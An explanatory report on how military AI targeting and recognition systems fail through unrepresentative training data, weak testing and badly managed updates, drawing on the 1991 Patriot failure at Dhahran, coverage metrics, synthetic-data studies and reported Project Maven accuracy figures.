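# How military AI fails between design and field updates: data, testing and model changes

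## How can a mistake in design end as harm in the field?

Armed forces now use machine-learning software to find vehicles in drone video, propose targets and summarise intelligence reports. Such a system can fail in use because of a decision someone made long before. Developers may have trained it on images that do not resemble the place where a unit uses it, or a programme office may have cut testing short. The mistake may also come after release, if someone breaks a working model by changing it or fails to update one that no longer works. Different organisations often make these decisions, and months or years can pass between them, so the people who could catch a mistake may never hear of it.

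### A model that labels vehicles

In a hypothetical system, a small drone carries a daylight camera, and a model processes the video. The model draws a box around each vehicle and gives it one of four labels: armoured vehicle, military truck, civilian vehicle or ambulance. It also gives each label a score between 0 and 1. If the label is a military one and the score exceeds a threshold the developers chose, the vehicle appears on an analyst's screen, and the analyst decides whether to pass its position to the staff who plan strikes.

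Developers train a model to recognize trucks from examples instead of programming in what a truck looks like. They collect images, and people mark and correctly label the vehicles in them to produce the training data. The model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. During training, a program runs an image through the formula, measures how far the output is from the human label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the gap. It goes through the whole collection many times. By the end, the model reproduces the human labels well on those images, but it may not work on others.

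To test a model, developers hold some labelled images back from training and score the model on them. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) identifies one source of harm in this process: large public image collections often cover some kinds of image far better than others, so a model can score well on them and still do badly on the images that matter. A vehicle recogniser has the same weakness if all its training and test images come from the same summer flights. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in the cold. These are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use.

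The recogniser labels something in front of a sensor. A targeting decision-support system combines such labels with other information and gives staff a list of possible targets or a recommended action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when programmers built them as hand-written decision trees. Machine learning has since replaced much of that rule-writing with training on data. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, which brings together satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Its vision models detect and track objects, its language software extracts intelligence from text, and, by Palantir's account, the system alerts users when conditions they have set are met. In a product like that, a wrong label from one component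 becomes an input to the next. Vendors also advertise large language models, general-purpose systems that produce text, for drafting briefings and reports. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always transfer to another. The warning applies to testing too, because a tester can check a vehicle label against the vehicle, but it is much less clear what to check a recommended target against.

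### The stages of a system's life

Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, list ten phases, from pre-design to decommissioning, in line with a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024. A coarser division is enough to locate most faults:

- **Requirement.** The military customer states what the system is for and sets its operating envelope: the places, seasons, sensors, targets and tactics for which it is meant to work. For the recogniser this might be one region, all year round, with one type of camera.
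- **Data and training.** Developers gather and label examples, then fit the weights.
- **Testing.** Developmental testing looks for faults and checks the system against its specification. Operational testing puts it in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit for the mission.
- **Fielding.** The programme releases the system to forces for real use.
- **Monitoring.** Someone compares performance in use with performance in the tests, provided that anyone records it.
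- **Update.** A model update is any change to the weights, version, thresholds or supporting data of a fielded model that can change its outputs. Going back to the previous version is a rollback.
- **Withdrawal.** The force takes the system out of use.

At a checkpoint between stages, a designated authority has to see specified evidence before the system may proceed or stay in use. The stages do not always run in order, because an update sends developers back to data and training while units go on using the old version. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through an imaginary "Targeting AI" programme and finds that the buyer has to settle during acquisition who will monitor the system, what evidence will trigger retraining and who will re-authorise a changed model.

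### Three patterns of failure

A failure chain is a sequence in which a fault from one stage passes later checks and contributes to harm in use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the US Defense Department's AI office, defines harm as undesirable impact on people, property, the environment, society or mission outcomes. This includes both a strike on the wrong vehicle and an enemy missile that a defence system fails to stop.

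Sometimes one fault is enough to cause harm. Suppose a technician sends the drones a settings file that swaps the display names of "ambulance" and "armoured vehicle", and the analyst sees only symbols on a map. The camera and the model work as designed and the analyst follows procedure, but the analyst still passes ambulances on as armoured vehicles.

In other cases a check exists but misses the fault. Suppose the recogniser's training images contain no snow, and testers draw the test images from the same summer flights. The recogniser scores well, and the drone is sent to a winter front. The missing snow causes the failure there, and the test could not reveal the gap because its images had no snow either. A human reviewer is also a check, but may be a weaker one than the organisation assumes. MITRE's *Five AI Fails* (2021) cites an experiment in which a robot was supposed to lead 42 people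 out of a simulated fire. The robot got lost and passed obvious exits, but 37 of the 42 kept following it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) names unclear escalation paths and weak change control among the organisational conditions that affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure.

The remaining pattern, in which two faults cause harm only in combination, is the hardest to find in advance. Suppose the recogniser mislabels ambulances when it films them from a steep angle, and the planning staff's list of protected sites lacks a new field hospital. The mislabelling sends the hospital's position to the staff as a possible target, and the gap in the list means they don't reject it. A tester who examined only the model or only the list might well accept the error as tolerable. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a related civilian failure in *Towards Trustworthy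 Physical Intelligence*. The perception software of a self-driving taxi in San Francisco misclassified the situation, its planning software then began to pull over instead of staying put, and the car dragged a pedestrian along the street.

In real cases the patterns overlap, so it takes care to work out what each fault caused. One method is to imagine the case without one of the faults, keeping everything else as close as possible to what happened, and ask whether the harm would still have occurred. Ladkin (2015) applies this test to a well-documented military software failure in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*.

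### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, contained no learned model in 1991; programmers had written all its rules by hand. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a warehouse used as a US barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot unit, Alpha Battery, was guarding the nearby air base and did not fire. The US General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, examined the software and the Army's records and published its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

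Engineers designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 mph). They expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army placed batteries in generally permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5 (3,750 mph). Both the targets' speed and the batteries' running time exceeded what the system was designed for. Ladkin points out that the GAO report does not make clear whether the written requirements ever set a limit on running time.

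Running time mattered because the Patriot relied on its clock to track targets. After the radar detected an object, the computer predicted where the object would appear next and processed only the radar returns from that area, called the range gate. An object inside the gate counted as a confirmed Scud. The prediction depended on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number, so the computer multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endlessly many digits, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by one part in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the computed time was therefore off by about a third of a second.

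GAO calculated how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told the auditors that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 percent, which happens after about 20 hours of running. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat above the Mach 5 given in the same report. At Mach 5, the last distance in the table would be nearer 575 metres, but the target would still be far outside the gate.

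Skeel noticed that the clock error alone should not have caused a large tracking error. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if the computer converts both times with the same slightly wrong factor, nearly all of the error cancels in the subtraction, however long the clock has run. He attributes the problem to one of the wartime software changes. Programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast missiles, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full accumulated error remained. If he is right, the update made a previously harmless flaw dangerous. GAO does not mention the incomplete change, and Skeel does not name his informants, but the arithmetic does not produce a large error without some such mismatch.

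Ladkin reaches a compatible result by removing one fault at a time. He finds two design faults: the imprecise conversion, and the use of time since start-up where time between detections would have been enough. Correcting either one would have prevented the miscalculation. He also wrongly describes a mis-aimed interceptor, when the battery never engaged the Scud, but his reasoning about the two faults does not depend on this. This part of the chain therefore fits the pattern in which faults do harm only together, and the long running time was the condition that exposed them.

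The Army then had two weeks to stop the error from causing harm. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift in the range gate after eight hours of operation. Israeli commanders had collected the data by attaching recorders to their batteries. US commanders had declined to do so because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Project officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time, so they thought the Israeli case was atypical. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February.

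Officials did not work out how long a Patriot battery could safely run. The range gate's shift grows in proportion to running time, so a 20 percent shift after eight hours means a 50 percent shift after 20 hours. On 21 February the Patriot project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not say how many hours that meant. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Officials blamed the time it took to arrange transport in wartime.

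The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) gives an earlier and partly different account, based on Army documents obtained by the Associated Press. In that account, the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February and no alert went out to operators. The dates are compatible if the tape took two more days to reach the battery, but the absence of an alert conflicts with the message of 21 February. The later audit looks more reliable on that point because it describes what the message contained. In both accounts, the crew received no figure they could have acted on.

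The software fault very probably explains why Alpha Battery did not fire, but the evidence cannot settle whether the 28 soldiers would have lived if it had. Army investigators called the fault the most likely explanation and said that nobody would ever know the exact reason. The US Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* records that a second Patriot battery was in range that evening but out of operation. Had it been working, it might have fired in Alpha Battery's place. Even if Alpha Battery had fired, it might have missed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed Scud in only about 9 percent of Patriot engagements.

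The Patriot case is good evidence about organisations. The designers' assumptions went out of date, and nobody compared them with how crews ran the system. The right office received a warning but passed it on without the one number that mattered. These failures could happen with any kind of software. The technical lessons apply much less well to learned models. The auditors could read the program instructions that caused the error, calculate its size for any running time, and check the Army's correction with the same arithmetic. Kapusta and colleagues write that modern learned models typically have no formal theory that guarantees their behaviour, and that small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output.

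The vehicle recogniser has no line of code about snow for an auditor to read, so testers can only estimate its error rate on snow-covered trucks from labelled pictures of them. Retraining on such pictures changes weights that also determine how the model labels everything else, so the new version may get a case wrong that the old one got right, which engineers call a regression. An early warning would also be harder to use than it was with the Patriot. The Patriot's error grew at a constant rate, so two numbers from Israel were enough to calculate when it would lose its target, but a recogniser's results in deep snow can't be calculated from its results in light frost.

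## What makes training data representative, and how can it be measured?

A dataset can only be representative of particular conditions, and nobody can check a claim that it represents "the world". For example, summer drone footage from one river valley may be excellent data for summer operations there and nearly useless for winter operations. Training data should therefore be compared with the operating envelope that the military customer has set. They are representative if they cover that envelope well enough for measured performance to predict performance in use.

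Engineers of self-driving cars call their version of the envelope an operational design domain. It sets out the weather, regions, times of day and types of road in which the car must work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every situation in such a domain, so test cases should at least cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

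Developers of learned systems often don't write down the range of conditions a system must handle. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, observe that the requirements are often only implicit in the training data. People want the system to cope with an open-ended world, so they resist setting limits and hope that a big enough dataset will include everything. But without a stated range, developers can't tell which images are missing.

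### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift can take several forms, which need different remedies. If *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label, then *P*(*x*) is how often each kind of image occurs, *P*(*y*) is how often each label is correct, and *P*(*y*|*x*) is the chance that a label is correct for a given image. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021) names the three standard forms of shift.

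In **covariate shift**, the images change but the right answer for any given image does not:

*P*<sub>train</sub>(*x*) ≠ *P*<sub>use</sub>(*x*), while *P*(*y*|*x*) stays the same.

Snow changes how an ambulance looks, but the correct label is still "ambulance". A model that had learned the correct rule for every possible image would still recognize it, but training does not ensure that a model learns such a rule. Novak describes an experiment in which Google researchers trained fifty versions of an image-recognition model by the same process. All fifty did well on the ordinary test, but their results varied widely on stress tests with altered images, so the ordinary test could not show which versions would handle those images well.

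In **prevalence shift**, also called label shift or prior-probability shift, the mix of labels changes while the appearance of each class does not:

*P*<sub>train</sub>(*y*) ≠ *P*<sub>use</sub>(*y*), while *P*(*x*|*y*) stays the same.

Developers may build a dataset in which half the objects are military vehicles. On a road far behind the front, the true share might be one in a hundred.

In **concept shift**, the right answer for the same image changes:

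*P*<sub>train</sub>(*y*|*x*) ≠ *P*<sub>use</sub>(*y*|*x*).

If an army runs short of trucks and starts to move soldiers in white delivery vans, a white van in an image may no longer be a civilian vehicle. This is concept shift, in which the correct label for the same kind of image changes. It is the hardest kind of shift to notice because the new images can look exactly like the old ones. An engineer can detect snow by comparing new images with old ones, without any labels, but detecting the change in how the vans are used requires new information about what was inside them.

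A real operation can produce all of these at once. A winter offensive brings snow, puts more military vehicles on the roads and gives both sides reasons to disguise them.

### How the share of snow changes a score

Take the vehicle recogniser from the previous section and assume that it labels 92 percent of vehicles correctly on clear ground but only 30 percent in snow. Both figures are invented, though users of Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone and satellite images, have reported accuracy about that low in snow. If *s* is the share of images with snow, then

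overall accuracy = (1 − *s*) × 92% + *s* × 30%.

| | Share of snow | From clear ground | From snow | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 5% | 87.4 | 1.5 | 88.9% |
| Winter operation | 60% | 36.8 | 18.0 | 54.8% |

The model is the same in both rows. An official who saw only the 88.9 percent figure would have no reason to expect a winter figure 34 percentage points lower, even though the test set contained some snow.

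The simplest remedy is to report subgroup accuracy, here the 92 and the 30, instead of a single average. This requires someone to record the conditions of each image, usually as metadata such as date, location, ground cover and camera angle. Subgroup accuracy exposes weaknesses only in conditions that someone thought to record. If no one noted whether a vehicle stood under trees, the effect of tree cover stays hidden in the average.

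Testers can also reweight the results they already have. Each image counts in proportion to how much more common its condition is in the operation than in the test set:

weight = share of the condition in use ÷ share of the condition in the test set.

Each snow image then counts 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12 times, and each image of clear ground counts about 0.42 times. The reweighted accuracy is 54.8 percent, and calculating it requires no new images. Developers can use the same weights in training so that errors on snow images change the model more.

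However, reweighting can't account for a condition that is absent from the test set, because there are no images to count more heavily. When a condition is rare, the estimate depends on very few images. A test set of 1,000 images with 5 percent snow has 50 snow images, of which the recogniser gets 15 right. One more correct answer would raise the winter estimate by more than a percentage point, to 56.0 percent. The method also assumes that planners know how much snow to expect and that the 50 test images show the kind of snow the unit will meet. It can't correct for concept shift, because it only changes how much the old labels count.

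### How rare targets change the value of an alarm

Prevalence shift can ruin a system's usefulness without making it any worse at recognising a single vehicle. Consider a simpler version of the recogniser that only flags military vehicles. It flags 90 percent of them, and it wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If *p* is the share of objects that are military,

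precision = 0.90*p* ÷ (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

For 10,000 objects, this gives:

| | Half are military | One in a hundred is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| Other objects | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |

When military vehicles are rare, at one in a hundred, about 85 of every 100 alarms are false. An analyst who trusted the alarms because of the test report would be wrong most of the time. Raising the score threshold reduces false alarms, but usually means missing more military vehicles. For even half the alarms to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent while still detecting 90 percent of the military vehicles.

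Developers often have good reason to balance the classes in training, since a model learns little about a vehicle that hardly ever appears. But precision measured on a balanced test set should not be used as an estimate of precision in the field. If the test report gives the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, planners can combine them with their own estimate of *p* to calculate the precision to expect. Those two rates hold only if each class looks as it did in the test, so a winter operation would change them too.

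### Faults that more data do not cure

Random noise, such as scattered labelling mistakes, averages out as a dataset grows, but a systematic fault in collecting or labelling does not, according to DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation of a software package for checking datasets. For example, if labellers mark ambulances as military trucks because they cannot make out the markings from a steep angle, ten times as many images labelled by the same people will reinforce the model's error.

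The usual test will not detect this fault either, because the same people labeled the held-out images. A model that calls these ambulances military trucks will be scored as correct. To find the fault, someone has to compare a sample of the labels with better evidence, such as photographs from the ground.

A missing class is a fault in the list of labels. The recogniser has no label for allied vehicles, so it will correctly label an allied armoured vehicle "armoured vehicle", and the vehicle will then appear on the analyst's screen as a possible target. More images of allied vehicles would only raise the system's confidence that they are armoured. A finer list of vehicle types helps when the two sides use different equipment, but Russia and Ukraine both operate the BTR-80 troop carrier. The image may not show which side a vehicle belongs to, in which case the system needs another source, such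 as the reported positions of friendly units.

Labels can also stand for something no camera can record, most importantly hostile status. Developers instead use a proxy, something a sensor can measure. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), discusses prepaid phone cards and movement in armed groups as proxies for being a fighter. But in some communities many civilians use prepaid phones, and groups of men carry weapons to hunt or celebrate. If developers label people as fighters because they fit such a pattern, the model learns the pattern. It can then score very well against its labels even though nobody has measured how often it identifies fighters correctly.

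### How bias enters, by SIPRI's account

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier SIPRI paper by Blanchard and Bruun (2024), distinguishes two meanings of "bias" that are sometimes confused. In the neutral sense, a self-driving car trained on data from London is biased towards London, which may be just what its owner wants. In the value-laden sense, a system is biased if it treats some groups of people unfairly. States that raise bias in talks on military AI are mostly worried about unfair treatment, and SIPRI's later report uses the word that way.

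SIPRI traces this bias to society, development and use. Existing inequalities shape the data before any developer touches it. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a system for identifying protected buildings that treats Western church architecture as the standard for all of them. During development, people bring their assumptions into the system through the labels and proxies they choose. During use, the population can change. SIPRI cites figures that people with disabilities make up around 16 percent of a population in peacetime and up to 30 percent during conflict. As in the snow calculation, if a model often fails to detect people in wheelchairs, its count of civilians gets worse as the share of wheelchair users rises.

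As a result, a system may misidentify a civilian as a target or fail to detect civilians who are present. Commanders have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, so an estimate that leaves out undetected civilians makes the attack look more acceptable than it is. Participants in SIPRI's workshop considered a hypothetical loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area before it attacks, trained to recognise surrender by arms raised above the head. Several objected that people signal surrender differently in different cultures. Surrender is also rare, so datasets contain few examples of any form of it.

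SIPRI based the report on published literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed invented cases. The report makes a good case that these mechanisms are plausible, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in any fielded system. To improve the data, it mainly recommends collecting recent examples from the place where a system is meant to be used. SIPRI acknowledges that armed forces would then need to gather more information about local people and intrude further on their privacy. Many military systems start from private companies' general models, and SIPRI doubts that those companies can foresee where a force will use them.

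### Counting combinations of conditions

Subgroup accuracy checks one condition at a time, so it can miss faults that occur only when conditions combine. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) cites a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but detected snow instead. Its training data had plenty of huskies and snow but lacked huskies in snow.

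Combinatorial coverage measures such gaps. An engineer first lists the factors that matter and the possible values of each. Next, the engineer chooses how many factors to combine at a time, a number written *t*, and counts which combinations occur in the data. The coverage of a dataset *D* is

*CC*<sub>t</sub>(*D*) = combinations of *t* values that occur in *D* ÷ combinations of *t* values that are possible in the envelope.

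Here are four imaginary flights that supply training images:

| Flight | Ground | Time | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snow | Midday | Steep |
| 2 | Snow | Midday | Shallow |
| 3 | Bare | Midday | Steep |
| 4 | Bare | Evening | Shallow |

Every value occurs at least once, so coverage for *t* = 1 is 100 percent. For *t* = 2, there are three pairs of factors with four combinations each, and ten of the twelve combinations occur. The missing two are snow in the evening and a steep angle in the evening, so coverage is 10 ÷ 12, or 83 percent. For *t* = 3, coverage drops to four of eight, or 50 percent. The list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage, because the programme office can use it to decide which flights to order next.

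A second measure compares two datasets directly. Set-difference coverage is the share of combinations in the target data, where the force wants to use the model, that do not occur in the source data, on which developers trained it:

*SDCC*<sub>t</sub>(*T* \ *S*) = combinations in *T* but not in *S* ÷ combinations in *T*.

A score of zero means the training data contain every combination that will occur where the model is used. The score depends on direction, so a model may be safe to move from one region to another but not the other way round.

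Both measures depend on choices that people make beforehand. Coverage doesn't account for factors that nobody listed. Continuous quantities such as brightness must first be divided into bins, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes, and the percentage depends on the bins chosen. The paper also acknowledges that other researchers have criticised earlier uses of coverage in deep learning.

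### What the satellite experiments found

In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), Cody, Adams and colleagues, including Lanus and Freeman, tested the idea on satellite images of California. They trained a model on about 22,000 images from the south of the state to decide whether an image contained an aircraft, then applied it to about 10,000 from the north. To measure coverage, they used twelve colour statistics, such as average redness and variation in brightness, and sorted the values of each into three bins. Pairing each bin with each label, "plane" or "no plane", gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

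The southern images contained 60 of the 72 pairs and the northern images 67. Eight of the 67 northern pairs, or 12 percent, did not occur in the south, and all eight involved images with planes. Only one of the 60 southern pairs was missing from the north. The model trained in the south reached 93 percent accuracy on northern images, five points short of the team's 98 percent target. Lanus and Freeman report that the model trained in the north lost no accuracy on southern images. The difference in coverage therefore correctly predicted which model would transfer worse, but this is only one pair of regions, and a random guess would be right half the time.

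The team also used the gaps to choose new training data. They searched the northern set for images with combinations of five values that the southern set lacked, added these to the southern training data and retrained the model:

| Northern images added | Accuracy, images chosen by gap | Accuracy, same number chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 96% | 95% |
| 157 | 97% | 95% |

These figures come from the charts. The accompanying text gives gains over the original model that are about a point smaller, but the advantage over random choice is the same. The team rightly removed the added images from the test set, but the 146 images chosen by gap were probably harder than average, so taking them out of the 10,000 would have made the remaining test easier. If the original model had got all 146 wrong, removing them would by itself raise its accuracy from 93 to about 94.4 percent. This effect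 could account for some or all of the one- or two-point advantage over random images. A fairer experiment would score both models on the same fixed set of northern images.

Lanus, Lee and Freeman later studied which factors belong in the count, using RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images with labelled aircraft. They left one condition out of the training data, trained a model from scratch and compared its results on test images with and without that condition, keeping the amount of data and the settings constant. The table gives p-values for precision and for recall, the share of real aircraft that the model finds. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

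| Factor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome (type of landscape) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Average image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Greatest camera tilt | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

The evidence for landscape and hour of day is strong. The evidence for season is doubtful, since one p-value around 0.04 among ten tests could easily be luck. P-values also don't measure how large the loss was. A factor that hardly matters for aircraft on open tarmac may matter a lot for trucks at the edge of a wood, so a military programme would have to repeat the tests with its own targets.

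Plain coverage is also weak because it counts a combination as covered even if only one image shows it, and one picture of an ambulance in snow won't teach a model much. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), including Kuhn and Kacker of the US standards institute NIST, therefore measured how often each combination occurs. In a pilot study on one public dataset with several older types of learning algorithm, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Adding more data did not always remove the effect. So there is no simple rule that every combination should occur equally often, and it is unclear whether the findings apply to large image models.

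Civil aviation is moving towards using both kinds of check. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) follows guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency. Engineers first check whether the frequencies in a dataset reflect the operating domain and add data where there is too little. They check whether the combinations are complete only after this step, because each addition changes the mix. The study used simulated near-collisions, which are much easier to produce on demand than pictures of an enemy's vehicles.

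For a military user, measuring coverage is most useful for deciding before a mission whether to use a model. Lanus, Lee and Freeman give the example of a sponsor with a model trained in the desert and a mission planned in the Arctic. If the model's training data covers Arctic conditions well enough, the force uses it. If another model covers them better, the force uses that one. Otherwise, it can alert operators when conditions fall into a gap in the data, or collect or synthesise the missing data and retrain. The comparison requires only metadata, so planners can make it before anyone has photographed the target area. However, high coverage is weak evidence that a model will work, and it should not replace a test on real images from the area.

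### Scarce data and synthetic images

Armed forces often can't simply collect the training data they lack. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) explain that access to operational imagery is often restricted, and that filming every vehicle from all relevant distances and angles and in all surroundings costs too much or is impossible. Although the researchers work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a defence branch, they built their dataset from 959 photographs collected from the web.

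An enemy makes training data less representative by changing what the sensors record. Crews hide vehicles under nets, build decoys and alter outlines. If they learn that a recogniser fails in woodland, they have a reason to move there. The share of difficult images in an operation then depends partly on the gaps in the training data, so planners cannot predict it from weather forecasts alone.

Synthetic images are the obvious substitute. Fokkinga and colleagues covered 15 classes of vehicle, including the Leopard tank and the BTR-80. They gave an image generator either 8 or 24 real photographs of each class and used it to produce 150 images per class in varied surroundings. They trained a detector on the real photographs alone or on the real and generated images together, and tested every version on the same set of 449 real photographs. They scored each version by mAP<sub>50</sub>, which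 averages detection performance over the classes and counts a predicted box as a match if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

With 8 real photographs per class, the generated pictures raised the score by up to 8.0 points. Guiding the generator with outlines from 3D models, which fix the vehicle's pose and the viewpoint, added a further 4.1 points. With 24 photographs, the outlines gave no further gain. So generated pictures help most when real photographs are very scarce, as is common in military work.

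The experiment does not show that generated pictures make a dataset representative of an operation. The test photographs came from the same web collection as the training photographs, and neither set had to match a particular drone, region or season. Generated pictures can also introduce new label errors. The software labelled each picture with the class its generator was meant to produce, so a badly drawn Leopard was still labelled a Leopard. The researchers inspected the pictures and found that the boxes fitted the vehicles well, but mistakes in the vehicle itself, such as a wrong turret, are harder to spot than a misplaced box.

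*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review, cites a study in which adding a large set of simulated images to a small real set improved the detection of military vehicles. More variety in the simulation improved it further. The review also recommends using synthetic images to test detectors. A tester can render the same truck in the same place, change only the snow and see when detection fails, which is almost impossible to do with real vehicles. But the review treats the step from synthetic to real images as a particularly difficult shift in its own right.

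*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) examined civilian traffic detection with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Detectors trained only on output from CARLA, a driving simulator, did poorly on real recordings, and performance rose almost linearly with the share of real data in training. The gap between simulated and real data may be smaller for ordinary cameras, but the result is a reason to treat simulated data as a supplement until someone has tested the particular sensor.

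Synthetic images can also make coverage misleading. If a dataset has no pictures of ambulances in evening snow, adding two hundred rendered ones would raise the coverage percentage even if the rendered snow looked nothing like real snow. Testers should count real and synthetic images separately, and use real images for any accuracy figure that a commander will rely on.

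## What has happened when military AI met conditions missing from its data?

Armed forces seldom publish accuracy figures for their recognition software. The public figures come from an officer's remarks, an army corps that showed its system to a journalist, and intelligence staff who spoke anonymously. They are consistent with the expectation that a model does worse when its images change, but few include enough detail to show why a particular model failed. In two of the most cited cases, an Israeli system for marking suspected fighters and a US strike on an Iranian school, the main reported fault was not a gap in the range of training images.

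### A missile detector that was confidently wrong

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well at first, on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

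The misplaced confidence worried Simpson more than the low accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its scores match its results, so that about 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Staff who trusted this program's confidence would have expected 10 mistakes in 100 detections and got about 75. A score threshold like the one in the vehicle recogniser would probably have removed few of these mistakes. The score comes from the same weights as the label, and nothing in ordinary training makes a model lower its score on unfamiliar images. To measure calibration in new conditions, a force needs labelled images from those conditions, which the developers lacked.

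Simpson's explanation is plausible, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure, since he also said that the Air Force should keep pursuing the technology. But the test changed the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles at once. Without a run that changed only the angle, nobody can say how much of the loss came from it.

The meaning of "accurate" is also unclear. If the program only had to decide whether an image contained a missile, and half the images did, tossing a coin would be right about 50 percent of the time. The 25 percent therefore probably refers to a harder task, such as finding each missile. Defense One gives neither the accuracy under good conditions nor the number of images, so the size of the drop is unknown. The program was experimental, and the account does not connect it to a real strike.

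### Project Maven away from the desert

Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme to analyse drone footage (GZERO Media, 2026). It later led to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines many sources of information and helps staff plan strikes. People call both "Maven", but a vision model's accuracy at recognising objects does not measure how well the larger system performs.

The best-known accuracy figures come from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson recalls that the corps gave her an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System in about 2023. Bloomberg published her article with the corps's figures in 2024. A review called *Point, click, destroy* includes further figures from her 2026 book on Maven.

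| Who or what did the recognising | Conditions | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts, 18th Airborne Corps | Overall | 84% |
| Maven | Overall | About 60% |
| Maven | Snow | Below 30% |
| Maven models | Afghanistan | 70% |
| Maven models | Philippines | 30% |

The review attributes the drop in the Philippines to the background behind people, which was thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. That would make sense if the models had learned to rely on the contrast between a person and pale soil. But a move from Afghanistan to the Philippines can also change the aircraft, the camera height, the haze and what people wear. Unlike the RarePlanes results, the Maven figures don't come from an experiment that changed one condition at a time, so they are good evidence that performance fell but weaker evidence of why.

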